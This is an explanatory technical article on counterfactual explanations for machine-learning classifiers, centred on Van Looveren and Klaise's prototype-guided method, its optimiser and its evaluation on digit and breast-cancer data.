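# Prototype-guided counterfactual explanations and what a counterfactual shows about a model

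## What is a counterfactual explanation?

A counterfactual explanation explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving a changed input for which the output would have been different. Most work on counterfactual explanations concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A classifier might sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", or images of handwritten digits into the numerals 0 to 9. Many other explanation methods score each input feature by how much it contributed to the output, whereas a counterfactual explanation shows the difference between the real input and a hypothetical one that the model assigns to another class.

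Suppose a lender trains a classifier on past loan applications, each described by three numbers: annual income, outstanding debt and years in the present job. For a new application, the classifier returns a probability for each class. An applicant with an income of £30,000 gets 0.7 for "refuse" and 0.3 for "approve", so the lender turns her down. If the lender raises the income in her application and changes nothing else, the probability of "refuse" falls, and once it drops below 0.5 the predicted class switches to "approve". The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class switches. If this application crosses it a little below £45,000, the lender can tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The two incomes come from the opening example in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell,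 2017); the probabilities are added here for illustration.

The current application is the original instance, usually written x0, and the changed application is the counterfactual, x_cf. The difference between them is the perturbation, δ, so x_cf = x0 + δ. Here δ is +15,000 for income and zero for everything else. But the applicant could also have crossed the boundary by paying off debt, or by doing a little of both, and every input on the other side of the boundary is a counterfactual of some kind. A method therefore needs a rule for picking one, and the choice of rule matters a great deal.

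### The proposal of 2017

Wachter and colleagues wrote for people affected by automated decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was about to take effect, and legal scholars disagreed over whether it contained a "right to explanation". Companies had trade secrets to protect, and a network with millions of parameters may have no logic that a layperson could follow, even if its owner disclosed everything. Wachter and colleagues therefore started from what a person wants an explanation for. They list three aims: to understand why the decision was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. They argue that none of these requires an account of the model's internal workings.

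Their definition has the form "the score was p because these variables had these values; with those other values, and all other variables constant, it would have been p′". They adapted it from the philosophy of knowledge, which uses a similar conditional to describe what someone's belief depends on: if q were false, S would not believe p. Such a statement can be true even when the belief is silly. In a footnote, they give the example of a person who trusts somebody because he is a Capricorn. His star sign explains the belief even though it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation describes the model's output without implying anything about what causes people to repay loans.

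To find the counterfactual they hold the trained model f fixed and search over inputs x′ for the smallest value of

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x0, x′),

where y′ is the score they want and d measures distance from the original instance. They raise λ step by step until the score comes close enough to y′. For d they recommend adding up the absolute change in each feature, after dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of its values from their median). The division puts features with different scales on an equal footing. The use of absolute changes tends to leave most features exactly where they were, which makes the explanation short.

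Their own test shows how much the explanation depends on d. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade-point average and score on the law school entrance exam, and asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance produced a counterfactual with a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4, and an exam score of 20.6. With the recommended distance, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. Changing only the experimenters' definition of "close" turned an explanation mostly about grades into one entirely about the exam.

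The title *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* best describes what the applicant receives. She gets a sentence about her income and needs to know nothing about weights or layers. The search for that counterfactual, however, uses a gradient-based optimiser, the same kind of tool that trains the network, and gradients are easiest to get with direct access to the model. An outsider who can only submit inputs and read scores has to estimate the gradients from many queries. The paper also concedes that counterfactuals may not be enough where it is important to understand how a system functions.

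### The unguided objective

Research on counterfactuals for images and for problems with several classes mostly starts from a slightly different formula. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, take it as the baseline that their own method improves on. The search looks for the δ that minimises

c · L_pred + β · L1 + L2.

Unguided search looks for a small perturbation that changes the model's prediction, without guiding the perturbed input toward real examples of the new class.

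The prediction term, L_pred, comes from Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*. With all probabilities taken at the changed input x0 + δ, it is

L_pred = max( p(original class) − max p(other class), −κ ).

The inner maximum picks out the strongest rival to the original class. For the refused application, L_pred starts at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. It falls as income rises, reaches zero at the decision boundary and turns negative beyond it. The constant κ, which is zero or more, sets a floor. With κ = 0.2 the search keeps gaining until "approve" leads by 0.6 to 0.4, and after that a further lead is worth nothing. With κ = 0 the gain stops at the boundary itself, while the other two terms go on charging for every bit of distance, so the result comes to rest on the boundary or barely past it. That is the setting in the examples of Seldon's *CFProto*, the documentation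 for the software version of Van Looveren and Klaise's method. (Dhurandhar and colleagues compute the term from the network's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, so their κ is on another scale.)

L_pred does not specify a target class. It only requires that some class other than the original one score highest, so with three or more classes the search usually ends in whichever other class is closest. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe a business invoice that a network had rated as medium risk. A perturbation could have changed the rating to low or high, and the search changed it to high because that was closer.

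L1 is the sum of the absolute changes in the features, and L2 is the sum of their squares. Changing one feature by 1 and changing ten features by 0.1 each give the same L1, but L2 is 1 for the single change and 0.1 for the ten, so L2 alone favours many small changes. L1 counters this because it adds β to the loss per unit of change, however small the change. A feature stays at exactly zero change unless moving it lowers c · L_pred by more than β per unit. The optimiser applies this rule directly by resetting the smallest entries of δ to zero after each gradient step and shrinking the rest by β. Both Dhurandhar and colleagues and Seldon use β = 0.1. A feature missing from δ may therefore still affect the model's output, but too weakly, at that point and with those weights, to outweigh the L1 penalty.

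The coefficient c sets how heavily the search penalizes failing to change the class. If c is too small, the L1 penalty cancels the perturbation and the class never changes. If c is too large, the class changes but the perturbation is no longer sparse, meaning limited to few or small changes. No one knows a good value in advance, so the search runs several times with different values of c. Dhurandhar and colleagues begin at 0.1 and allow nine rounds of 1,000 steps, multiplying c by ten after a round that fails. Seldon's software lowers c after a success, so that the penalties count for more in the next round. The search keeps the perturbation with the smallest β · L1 + L2 among those that changed the class. According to Van Looveren and Klaise, finding a workable c takes up most of the running time of unguided search.

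### Staying near the data

The unguided objective does not refer to the data, so the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary can produce an input unlike anything real. With images, the change may be too faint for a person to notice, as in adversarial examples built to fool classifiers. Wachter and colleagues had already recognized this problem, writing that if a counterfactual describes the closest possible world, it matters at least as much that the world is possible as that it is close.

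Dhurandhar and colleagues added a penalty for this in their Contrastive Explanation Method. Their counterfactuals are limited to what they call pertinent negatives, which are features that must be absent for the classification to hold. A doctor reasons this way when favouring flu over pneumonia because a patient with a cough and a fever has no chills or sputum. In the digit experiments, δ could therefore add ink to an image but not remove it.

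The penalty needs an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. An encoder compresses the input into a shorter list of numbers (the space of such lists is the latent space), and a decoder rebuilds the input from that list. Because the pair learns to do this on the training data, it reproduces familiar inputs well and strange ones badly. The reconstruction error can therefore serve as a measure of strangeness, and the objective gains a fourth term,

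L_AE = γ · ‖x_cf − AE(x_cf)‖²,

where AE(x_cf) is the rebuilt input and γ is a weight, 100 in the digit experiments. With the penalty on, the stroke that turns a 4 into a 9 came out much more pronounced. The evidence for the autoencoder consists of pictures like this one. The same paper does report a test with human judges, in which experts on purchasing fraud reviewed explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, but the authors ran that test without an autoencoder, on the ground that any combination of values on an invoice seemed reasonable.

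Van Looveren and Klaise point out a gap in the autoencoder penalty, L_AE. The autoencoder is trained on all the classes together, so L_AE is low near training data of any class, including around the original input. A counterfactual can therefore differ very little from the original input and still have a low penalty. In their example, changing a few pixels of a handwritten 5 makes the classifier label it a 3, even with the penalty applied. The autoencoder still reconstructs the altered image as a clear 5, because the penalty kept the image close to digits in general and the 5s were the closest.

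Van Looveren and Klaise make the same point with house prices. A model values a house at under £500,000, and the owner wants to know what would raise it above that figure. Increasing only the number of bedrooms is enough. Because just one feature has changed, the altered house is still fairly close to the data as a whole. But it is unusual among the houses in the data priced above £500,000, because its floor area is still that of a cheaper house. They call such a counterfactual hard to interpret, though it is more exact to say that it lacks plausibility, which is resemblance to real examples of the new class. To address this, they add a term to the objective that penalises distance from a class prototype, a point that represents the new class.

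### Three uses

Whether the house with the extra bedrooms is a bad explanation depends on what the owner wants it for.

As advice to her, the counterfactual is poor. She could put up partition walls and the model would raise its valuation, but buyers might not pay more. Advice has to describe something a person can do, and changing one feature often changes others. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who raises her income by changing career, which alters other entries in her application. The advice also goes out of date if the lender retrains the model before she applies again, so they suggest that a lender could commit by contract to honour the counterfactual for a set period. Plausibility helps when a counterfactual is used as advice, but it does not guarantee that anyone can make the change.

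A counterfactual can also help someone contest a decision. If the lender's file gives her income as £30,000 and she earns £45,000, the counterfactual shows that she was refused the loan because of this one error. It doesn't matter whether an applicant with her debts and the higher income would be typical. Wachter and colleagues defend their distance function partly on the ground that errors in a file tend to affect one entry at a time. In 2017 they held that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation, but the law has since changed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The scoring company had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The court's press release, *Automated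 credit assessment* (2025), states that she is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. It adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That would be a counterfactual explanation, although the court does not use the term or require one.

The remaining use, usually an auditor's or a developer's, is to learn what the model relies on. A model relies on a feature if its output depends on that feature over a stated range of inputs while the other features stay fixed. The odd house may be the most useful answer here, since it shows that bedrooms alone can move the valuation. Wachter and colleagues allow this sort of inference in one direction only. In the law-school test, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which Wachter and colleagues take as evidence that the prediction for those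 students depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but they warn that nothing follows from this about whether race was irrelevant. Even the positive inference needs care when δ contains several features, or when another definition of distance would have put different features there. The model may depend on the features in δ across many inputs, or those features may only be part of the smallest change that crosses the nearest part of the boundary.

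## How does a class prototype steer the search?

With the prototype term, L_proto, added, the full objective of Van Looveren and Klaise is

c · L_pred + β · L1 + L2 + L_AE + L_proto,

and the autoencoder penalty, L_AE, becomes optional. They wanted L_proto to shorten the search, without much tuning of the weights, as well as to make the counterfactual more plausible. Whether it does either depends on which point serves as the prototype. They give one algorithm for users who have an encoder and another for users who don't.

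### Averaging encoded examples

The idea of representing a class by an average comes from few-shot learning, where a classifier recognises a class from a handful of examples by comparing each new input with the class averages. The counterfactual search uses class averages as follows.

1. Take a representative sample of the training data and label every example with the model's own prediction. The true labels play no part, so a handwritten 4 that the model takes for a 9 goes in with the 9s. Label x0 in the same way.
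2. Pass the sample and x0 through the encoder.
3. Within each class i, sort the encoded examples by their distance from ENC(x0) and average the K nearest: proto_i = (1/K) · Σ ENC(x_k), with k running from 1 to K.
4. Leave out the class of x0. Among the others, find the class j whose prototype lies nearest to ENC(x0).
5. Add L_proto = θ · ‖ENC(x0 + δ) − proto_j‖² to the objective, and search for the δ that minimises the whole.

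Suppose the encoder compresses each input to two numbers and ENC(x0) is (0, 0). The sample has three examples of class B, which encode to (1, 0), (3, 0) and (9, 0), and three of class C, which encode to (0, 3), (0, 4) and (0, 5).

| K | Prototype of B | Distance from x0 | Prototype of C | Distance from x0 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 3) | 3 | B |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | (0, 3.5) | 3.5 | B |
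| 3 | (4.33, 0) | 4.33 | (0, 4) | 4 | C |

With K = 3, the average for B includes the outlying example at (9, 0), so C becomes the nearer class and the search moves x0 toward C, even though the model and the input are the same in all three rows. Van Looveren and Klaise use K = 5 for handwritten digits, while the software averages the entire class unless the user sets K. According to Seldon's *Counterfactuals guided by prototypes on MNIST*, a worked example on a standard set of digit images, a low K typically gives a counterfactual that looks more like the original image and less like an average member of the new class.

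Van Looveren and Klaise justify using the average because, of all the points in the latent space, the mean has the smallest total squared distance to the encoded examples, which makes it a sensible stand-in for them. But the mean need not be the encoding of any possible input. For example, people write 7 with and without a crossbar, and an average over both kinds could fall between them, where there are no encodings of real digits. A small K lowers that risk, because the examples nearest to x0 are more likely to be alike.

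When the user sets K, the released software ranks classes differently from the paper. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cfproto* uses the average of the K distances, whereas the published algorithm uses the distance to the average point. The two rules agree in the example above because each class lies on a straight line from x0. They disagree if the two nearest examples of one class encode to (4, 3) and (4, −3), while those of a rival class both encode to (0, 4.5). The first class's points are each 5 away from x0, but their average, (4, 0), is only 4 away. The rival is 4.5 away under either rule, so the paper's rule selects the first class and the software selects the rival. Anyone who uses the software to reproduce a result from the paper may therefore get a different target class.

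The weight θ sets the strength of the pull. With K = 2 and θ = 100 (the θ Seldon uses for its digit examples), L_proto starts at 100 × 2² = 400 in the example and drops to 100 once the encoding has moved halfway to B's prototype. At c = 1, c · L_pred cannot exceed 1. The prototype term can therefore easily outweigh the classifier's, though this comparison is only an illustration because latent distances have no natural scale. In their digit experiments, Van Looveren and Klaise set θ to 200 when they use L_proto without L_AE and to 100 when they use both. They chose a high value because L_proto measures distance in the compressed latent space, while L_AE measures error over the full image.

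The search changes an image's pixels to bring its encoding closer to the prototype in the latent space. Because the encoder is a neural network, the optimiser can calculate how each pixel affects the encoding and adjust the pixels accordingly.

### Using a real example instead

An encoder needs training, and a table with 30 columns may not be worth compressing. The other algorithm works on the original features. It labels a sample with the model's predictions, as before, and stores the examples of each class in a k-d tree, a data structure that splits the data along one feature at a time so that a computer can find near neighbours without measuring the distance to every example. For each class other than that of x0, the algorithm looks up the k-th nearest example to x0. Whichever of these lies closest becomes the prototype, and the term is

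L_proto = θ · ‖x0 + δ − proto_j‖².

Here k selects the k-th nearest example in each class, and the algorithm doesn't average any examples. If the six points in the table's example were feature values instead of encodings, k = 1 would give the prototype (1, 0). With k = 2, the prototype would be B's second-nearest example, (3, 0), which is 3 away, while C's is 4 away. With k = 3, it would be C's third-nearest example, (0, 5), because B's is 9 away. As with the encoder, changing k can change the target class.

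The advantage of using a real example as the prototype, rather than an average of encodings, is that the model has already assigned it to the other class, so the predicted class must change somewhere on the straight line from x0 to the prototype. An average doesn't guarantee this. However, a single example may be unusual for its class, especially at k = 1, where it is the one closest to x0.

### The optimiser

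Both algorithms minimise the objective with FISTA, short for "fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm". The L1 term has a kink at zero, where its slope is undefined, so FISTA leaves it out of the gradient and deals with it separately. Each step has four parts:

- Move the input a little in the direction that lowers the other terms fastest.
- Shrink δ by β, as in unguided search. With β = 0.1, an entry of 0.25 becomes 0.15 and an entry of 0.07 becomes 0.
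- Pull any feature that has left its permitted range back to the nearest limit.
- Continue some way in the direction of the latest change. This is momentum, and in Seldon's code the fraction is n/(n + 3) at step n, so it builds up from zero to nearly one.

The user sets the permitted range, for all features or for each one separately. If both limits equal a feature's original value, that feature cannot change. A lender can use this to keep an applicant's age out of the advice.

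Textbook FISTA shrinks each change by β times the step size. Seldon's code shrinks it by β itself, although the step size starts at only 0.01 and falls to zero over the run. The effective penalty per unit of change is therefore β divided by the step size, rather than the β in the written objective. With β = 0.1 the penalty starts at 10, so a feature leaves its original value only where the other terms fall by more than 10 per unit of change, and this threshold rises as the step size falls. This fits Seldon's report of a 7 becoming a 9, where the early steps steer the image toward a 9 and the later ones make the perturbation sparser. It probably also helps explain why unguided search takes so long to find a workable c. Class probabilities rarely respond that steeply to a single pixel, so c has to be large enough to compensate.

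Each round starts from x0 with a different c. Once a round has succeeded, Seldon's code sets the next c to the midpoint between the largest c that has failed (or zero, if none has) and the smallest that has succeeded. For example, if the search fails at 1 and succeeds at 10, it tries 5.5 next.

As in unguided search, the final counterfactual is the perturbation with the smallest β · L1 + L2 among those that changed the class, regardless of its L_proto. The prototype therefore determines where the path goes but is not used to choose a point on it. If the path enters class B early and then continues toward B's prototype, the points just past the decision boundary will usually have a lower value of this sum than those further along, so the counterfactual can end up well short of the prototype.

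The counterfactual need not belong to the prototype's class, because by default the code accepts any class other than the original. A search that heads toward the 9s can return a 4 if it passes through a region that the model labels 4.

### Searching without the prediction term

L_pred is the only term whose gradient depends on the classifier. For a black-box model, whose weights are hidden, the optimiser estimates that gradient by raising and lowering each feature slightly:

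∂f/∂x_k ≈ ( f(x + ε_k) − f(x − ε_k) ) / 2ε,

where f is the model's prediction function and ε_k is a change of size ε in feature k alone. That takes two predictions per feature. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features, so each step needs 1,568 predictions, and a run of 500 steps needs 784,000 for a single value of c.

The gradient of L_proto needs no predictions at all. In the k-d tree version it is 2θ · (x0 + δ − proto_j), which is a subtraction. In the encoder version it runs through the encoder, whose weights the user has. Van Looveren and Klaise point out that the prototype can therefore supply the direction on its own. The search drops L_pred and uses one prediction per step to check whether the class has changed, so 500 steps need 500 predictions. There is also no c left to tune, and a single round is enough. On the digit model this made the search roughly a hundred times faster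 than black-box search with numerical gradients. (Users who want to keep L_pred can have the software update its numerical gradient only every so many steps.)

Without L_pred, no term in the objective rewards crossing the decision boundary. The pull toward the prototype works against the penalties on distance, and the search settles where they balance. For the k-d tree version the balance is easy to work out. Ignoring L1, the sum

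‖δ‖² + θ · ‖x0 + δ − proto_j‖²

is smallest at δ = θ/(1 + θ) · (proto_j − x0). That is halfway to the prototype with θ = 1, 91% of the way with θ = 10 and 99% with θ = 100. A large θ therefore carries the input almost all the way to an example that the model has already placed in the other class, and it will normally cross the boundary before it gets there.

Shrinking can keep a feature from moving toward the prototype. Take θ = 10, as in Seldon's k-d tree example, with the software's default β and step size. At the first step, a feature that differs from the prototype by d moves by 0.01 × 2 × 10 × d = 0.2d. Shrinking cancels this move unless 0.2d is more than 0.1, so a feature that differs by 0.5 or less never moves. Seldon scales the features in that example to run from −0.5 to 0.5, so 0.5 is half the range. If the features that do move cannot together change the class, the search finds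 no counterfactual. Raising θ to 100 lowers the difference a feature must exceed from 0.5 to 0.05.

In this mode the classifier labels the sample and checks each step, but it does not influence the search direction within a run, which affects how faithful the explanation is.

### Features that are not numbers

Gradient steps require numerical inputs, but a loan application may also record categories, such as whether the applicant is an owner, a tenant or a lodger. Coding these as 1, 2 and 3 would impose an order and equal gaps without evidence for either. Van Looveren and Klaise instead estimate a distance between each pair of categories and place the categories on a line so that their spacing reflects those distances.

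One of the two distance measures, the Modified Value Distance Metric (MVDM), uses the model's predictions. Two categories are close if the model assigns similar proportions of their examples to each class. The distance is the sum, over all classes, of the absolute difference between the two proportions. Suppose the lender's model approves 60% of owners, 50% of tenants and 20% of lodgers, and rejects the rest. The distance between owners and tenants is then |0.6 − 0.5| + |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.2. The distance is 0.8 between owners and lodgers, and 0.6 between tenants and lodgers.

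The Association-Based Distance Metric (ABDM) computes the distance between two categories from the other columns of the table, without using the model. Owners and tenants, for example, are close if they have similar incomes, debts and so on. ABDM first sorts numerical features into bins. Then, for every other feature, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) to compare the feature's distribution among owners with its distribution among tenants, and adds up the results.

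Van Looveren and Klaise tried ABDM on the Adult dataset, US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. It put the education levels in the expected order: dropout, high-school graduate, associate degree, bachelor's, master's, professional school, doctorate. An earlier approach, which codes each category by how often it occurs, put dropouts between associate and bachelor's degrees. ABDM can fail when a feature is independent of all the others, because the other features then have the same distribution in each of its categories. Van Looveren and Klaise suggest MVDM for such cases, and the software can also combine the two.

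The method uses multidimensional scaling to place the categories in a plane so that the gaps between them match the distances as closely as possible. It then turns this layout into a line by taking the most outlying category as the origin and giving every other category its distance from that origin. In the loan example, lodgers get 0, tenants 0.6 and owners 0.8, before a final rescaling to the range of the other features. The search adjusts this number as it would any other feature, and before each prediction the method converts it back to the nearest category, so a lodger whose value has risen to 0.35 counts as a tenant.

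A single number per category cannot always preserve the distances between categories. Two categories equally far from the origin in different directions get the same value, even if they have little in common. With two classes, as in the loan example, MVDM avoids this because each distance is twice the gap in approval rates, so the categories fit exactly on a line, but ABDM doesn't guarantee such a fit.

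One counterfactual from the Adult data concerns a married 46-year-old man with a high-school education who does blue-collar work for a private employer. The model predicts that he earns $50,000 or less. In the counterfactual, he has a bachelor's degree and works for a state government, and everything else is the same.

### Choosing the class and rejecting weak results

A user may want to know about a class other than the nearest one. The supplier behind the medium-risk invoice, for example, would presumably rather have heard about "low" than "high". The prototype method lets the user list target classes, which limits both the prototypes the search considers and the classes it accepts. In one of Seldon's digit examples, the nearest prototype to a 9 is that of the 4s, so the default search returns a 4. When 7 is the only class listed, the search turns the same 9 into a 7.

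A threshold on the trust score can rule out counterfactuals that barely leave the original class. The trust score of a counterfactual is its distance from the prototype of the original class divided by its distance from the prototype of its new class, both measured in the latent space if there is an encoder. If the original class has its prototype at (−1, 0) and class B has its prototype at (2, 0), a counterfactual that encodes to (0.6, 0) scores 1.6/1.4, or about 1.14, and one that encodes to (1, 0) scores 2/1 = 2. With a threshold of 1.5, the search rejects the first even though the model assigns it to B. Closeness to a prototype affects which point the search returns only through this threshold, which is zero by default and so rejects nothing.

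### Later methods

Several later methods keep the prototype term but change other parts of the method. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (2021) uses the average of the nearest encoded examples as its prototype, mainly to make the search more efficient, and combines it with a causality-based approach to counterfactuals. *Semi-supervised counterfactual explanations* (2023) changes the encoder by training the autoencoder partly on examples with class labels. An ordinary autoencoder is trained only to reproduce its inputs, so it may not separate the classes in the latent space, and the nearest prototype may then be a poor guide to the nearest class.

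How much tuning the original method needs seems to depend on the problem. Van Looveren and Klaise tried values of θ from 10 to 200 on breast-cancer data and found that a broad range worked well, which suggests that it needs little tuning. *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* (2025) used Seldon's k-d tree version as a baseline for a different problem, explaining why a clustering algorithm puts a point in one group and not another. In every experiment, θ and the number of rounds for c needed manual tuning before the search produced valid counterfactuals. The runs also set β to zero, which removes the L1 penalty, so they don't directly test the original settings. But a user with a new kind of model should probably expect to do some tuning.

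For time series, such as heart recordings, an average can be a bad prototype. If two recordings contain the same spike at slightly different moments, their point-by-point average has two low bumps instead of a spike. Methods in this area therefore tend to start from a real example. The survey *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) lists Native Guide, from 2021, as a method guided by the "nearest unlike neighbour", the closest example of another class. The k-d tree version also uses this neighbour at k = 1. Native Guide replaces stretches of the original series using that neighbour. *IMFACT* (2026) also starts from the nearest neighbour in the target class, but splits both series into oscillating components of different frequencies. It replaces the original's components with the neighbour's, one at a time, until the model's prediction changes. The explanation shows which frequency components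 had to change rather than which moments in the series.

Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, explain a classifier of 12-lead heart recordings. They group the recordings in each class using a distance that tolerates small shifts in time. Each group's prototype is its medoid, the real recording with the smallest total distance to the rest. For a new patient, they align the prototype's heartbeats with the patient's and copy over only the segments that an importance score marks as relevant. Because they prepare the prototypes in advance, an explanation takes less than a second. The counterfactuals replaced 78% of the signal, so they were not very sparse despite the paper's title, and 81.3% of them reached the intended class. That rate varied by diagnosis, from 98.9% for myocardial infarction to 13.2% for hypertrophy. So copying segments from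 a typical case of a disease does not always move an input across the model's decision boundary, and a method that relies on prototypes still has to check the prediction.

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, object to prototypes that depend on the examples nearest to x0, because a slight change in x0 can change which examples those are, and sometimes the target class as well. They argue that if nearly identical inputs get very different counterfactuals, the explanations probably reflect "arbitrary model behaviour and algorithmic artefacts". They therefore fix the prototypes in advance. They train an autoencoder whose latent space holds several clusters for each class, using the classifier's predictions as labels, and take the centre of each cluster as a prototype.

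LAPACE, the method of Jiang and colleagues, encodes x0 as z and draws a straight line to each centre z_c of the target class, with no objective to minimise at this stage. The points on the line are (1 − τ) · z + τ · z_c, with τ running from 0 to 1. Decoding them gives a series of inputs that gradually changes from something like x0 into a typical member of the new class. Every input with the same target class ends at the same few prototypes, so the endpoints are stable. The prototypes are also synthetic, so the explanation reveals nobody's data. The autoencoder's training makes the decoded centres likely to be valid members of their class, but it doesn't guarantee this, although Jiang and colleagues hold that it is guaranteed. A user should therefore confirm it with the classifier.

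LAPACE also lets the user make a choice that Van Looveren and Klaise's selection rule makes automatically. An applicant who wants the smallest change can take the first approved point on the line. If she expects the lender to retrain the model before she applies again, she can pick a point further along, which the retrained model is more likely to approve.

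## Are prototype-guided counterfactuals better explanations?

Van Looveren and Klaise judge counterfactuals by how quickly the search finds them and how sparse and plausible they are. Most of their evidence that guidance improves the counterfactuals themselves, and not just the search speed, comes from IM1 and IM2, two scores they introduced. They did not ask people to read the explanations.

### Scoring resemblance to a class

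Both scores use autoencoders, as L_AE does, but they add a separate autoencoder for each class. An autoencoder that has only ever seen 3s should rebuild a 3 well and a 5 badly. Call the one trained on the counterfactual's new class AE_new, the one trained on the original class AE_old, and the one trained on all classes together AE. The first score is

IM1 = ‖x_cf − AE_new(x_cf)‖² / ( ‖x_cf − AE_old(x_cf)‖² + ε ),

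where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If AE_new rebuilds the counterfactual with an error of 30 and AE_old with an error of 20, IM1 is 1.5, and the counterfactual still resembles its old class more than its new one. A value below 1 means the reverse, so lower is better.

The other score compares two reconstructions with each other:

IM2 = ‖AE_new(x_cf) − AE(x_cf)‖² / ( ‖x_cf‖₁ + ε ).

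If both autoencoders turn the counterfactual into nearly the same image, the new class describes it about as well as the whole dataset does, and IM2 is low. The denominator is the sum of the absolute feature values, which is meant to make scores comparable across classes.

The classifier labelled the handwritten 5 a 3 after a few pixels changed. The altered image has an IM1 of 1.81, because the autoencoder for 5s rebuilds it better than the one for 3s. With the prototype term in the objective, the search produced a 6 instead. Its IM1 was 1.04, and IM2 fell from 0.15 to 0.12.

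The classifier affects IM1 and IM2 only through the labels it gives to x0 and x_cf, which determine which autoencoders to use. Suppose one classifier recognises a 6 by its closed loop and another by a single pixel in the corner. If both assign the same labels to x0 and x_cf, the counterfactual gets the same IM1 and IM2. The scores therefore measure how closely the counterfactual resembles a class and give no information about which features the classifier relies on.

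### The digit experiment

The main experiment used the MNIST digits and a convolutional network that labels 98.6% of the test digits correctly. For each of six objectives, Van Looveren and Klaise ran the search on 50 test images of each digit, three times per image with different random seeds. This gave 1,500 counterfactuals per objective. All six objectives contain β · L1 + L2 and differ in the terms they add.

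| Added terms | Time (s) | Gradient steps | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_pred (unguided) | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 | 0.165 |
| L_pred, L_AE | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 | 0.160 |
| L_pred, L_proto | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 | 0.109 |
| L_pred, L_AE, L_proto | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 | 0.126 |
| L_proto | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 | 0.110 |
| L_AE, L_proto | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 | 0.127 |

Adding the prototype term to unguided search cut search time by 77% and lowered IM1 from 1.56 to 1.16. Also dropping L_pred gave the shortest time and the lowest IM1. The autoencoder penalty lowered IM1 less than the prototype term, even though it penalises reconstruction error directly. Combining the two gave slightly worse scores than the prototype term alone.

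However, even the lowest average IM1 in the table is above 1. By this score, the guided digits were still a little closer on average to their original class than to their new one, although guidance narrowed the gap.

The scores also depend on K, the number of encoded examples averaged to form the prototype. As K rose from 2, IM1 and IM2 improved at first, because the prototype included examples further from the boundary with the original class. Both scores got worse again when the prototype averaged the entire class. Van Looveren and Klaise explain that such an average also includes examples close to other classes.

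Van Looveren and Klaise backed up the two scores with a statistical test. For each digit, the test compares the counterfactuals from the six objectives with real images that have the same label, picks the objective with the best fit, and checks whether each of the others fits significantly worse. For digits with more than 200 counterfactuals to compare, the objectives that fit significantly worse were mostly the two without L_proto. The researchers ran the test one class at a time because unguided search did well when they pooled all the digits. Most of its counterfactuals still looked like the originals, so as a group they resembled real digits.

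As expected, unguided search produced the sparsest counterfactuals. The prototype term reduced sparsity less than the autoencoder penalty did, though this advantage shrank for large K.

### A different digit

For the statistical test, Van Looveren and Klaise generated a larger set of counterfactuals, about 5,000 for most objectives, all from the same original images, and published how many ended up in each class. Compared with unguided search, adding the prototype term lowered the share that became 8s from 26% to 12% and the share that became 2s from 14% to 4%. It raised the share that became 9s from 13% to 20% and the share that became 0s from under 2% to 8%. Using the autoencoder penalty without a prototype raised the share of 8s to more than half.

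So guidance often changes the content of the explanation as well as its appearance. A counterfactual 8 shows what separates this image from an 8, which is different from what separates it from a 9. Neither counterfactual is wrong, but a reader who sees only one can't tell that a different search would have picked the other.

The same counts suggest that once the objective includes a prototype, the prototype determines this choice in most searches and the classifier has little influence. With L_pred and L_proto together, the search produced 788 threes, 231 twos and 1,017 nines. Without L_pred, it produced 788, 231 and 1,018.

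### The breast-cancer experiment

The other experiment used a table of 569 tumour samples, which a small neural network classified as benign or malignant. Each sample has 30 measurements of cell nuclei, made up of a mean, an error and a worst value for each of ten attributes, such as radius and texture. Van Looveren and Klaise trained on 550 samples and generated counterfactuals for the other 19, with five seeds each. They used the k-d tree version, so the prototype was a real tumour sample.

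The prototype term reduced the average search time from 2.68 to 0.35 seconds, IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94 and IM2 from 0.765 to 0.147. Without L_pred, the search took 0.22 seconds and IM1 was 0.88. Both of these IM1 averages are below 1, so by this score the counterfactuals were closer to their new class than to their original one. But the averages cover only 19 tumours, and running each one five times doesn't add new cases.

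The guided counterfactuals again changed more features, counting only changes of more than one standard deviation. The extra changes tended to be in other measurements of the same attribute. If the worst radius increases, the mean radius should usually increase too, and Van Looveren and Klaise regard this as a point in favour of guidance. I agree if the counterfactual is meant to describe a possible tumour. But an auditor who wants to know whether the classifier uses the mean radius learns less from such a counterfactual, because the mean may have changed only to stay consistent with the worst radius.

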